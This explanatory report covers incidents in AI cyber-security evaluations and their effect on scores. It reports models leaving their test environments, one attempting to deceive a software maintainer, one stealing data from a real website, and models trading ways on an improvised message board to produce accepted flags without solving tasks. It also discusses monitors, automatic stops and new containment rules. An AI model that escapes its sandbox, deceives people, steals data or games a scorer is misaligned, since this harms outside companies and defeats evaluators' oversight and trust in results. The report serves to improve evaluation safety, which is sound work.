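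Reviewers can misinterpret an incident even when they read the right transcript. In July, Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it decided that the models had been biased towards concluding they were in a simulation, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models said.

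### What the score measures after a model leaves the test

A model that leaves the test environment may no longer be doing the task that the evaluators are scoring. AISI was testing whether models could break into its simulated networks. If Mythos 5 had obtained the flag by deceiving a software maintainer, a simple scorer would have recorded a success even though the model had done a different task. Its attempts failed and used up time, so they are more likely to have lowered its score than raised it. The faulty instructions may also have lowered scores.

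Evaluators usually treat each run as an independent attempt, but a model that finds accounts and notes left by an earlier run has a head start. The results then depend partly on the order of the runs, so the 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent runs would.

In the Irregular case, the real website lacked common security measures, and Irregular says most leading models could easily exploit it. Stealing data from it is therefore weak evidence that a model could get through the simulated company's defences. None of the accounts covers whether the theft counted toward the model's score.

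The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example of how an evaluation score may not show whether a model did the task. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 are 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the models discussed on an improvised message board, where they traded ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the models had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks, and that the scorer would probably have accepted them.

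Automatic stops create a smaller version of the problem. If a model captures the flag in 30 of 100 runs and a monitor stops another 10, its success rate is 30% if the stopped runs count as failures and 33% if evaluators leave them out. If every stopped run would have succeeded, the rate would have been 40%. Evaluators should publish the number of stopped runs alongside the score, particularly when they compare models, because a model that breaks the rules more often will have more runs stopped. Whether a model stays within its limits is also a useful result.

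### New rules since August

AISI is giving its cyber tests the tighter network controls that its other evaluations already had, and it now requires a reason for any internet access. It is also adding live monitoring that can block actions, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Irregular is expanding its manual review and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. In August, Irregular announced an open white paper on how to run such evaluations safely.

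Irregular has also cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor. This is the safest option, but Irregular itself had pointed out that a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who use the internet. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators make a sealed environment the default and allow exceptions, depending on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Evaluators must also verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and confirm that the challenge is solvable.

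On October 16, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover near-misses as well as incidents, so OpenAI's June 27 alert would probably have qualified. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also call for shutdown policies that apply when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Without such a policy, a run could continue after its monitor crashed, which would make the stop condition useless. Before restarting, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.

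The practices are mainly for the organisations that run the tests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that they offer little to the outside companies that the models attack. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that an evaluator that discovers a faulty set-up months later should be able to tell each customer which of their runs used it. Without that information, a developer can't tell which of its published scores to withdraw.
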